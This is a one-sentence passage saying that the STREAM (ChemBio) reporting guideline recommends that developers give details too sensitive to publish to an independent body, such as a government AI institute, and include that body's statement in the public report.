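When details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report.
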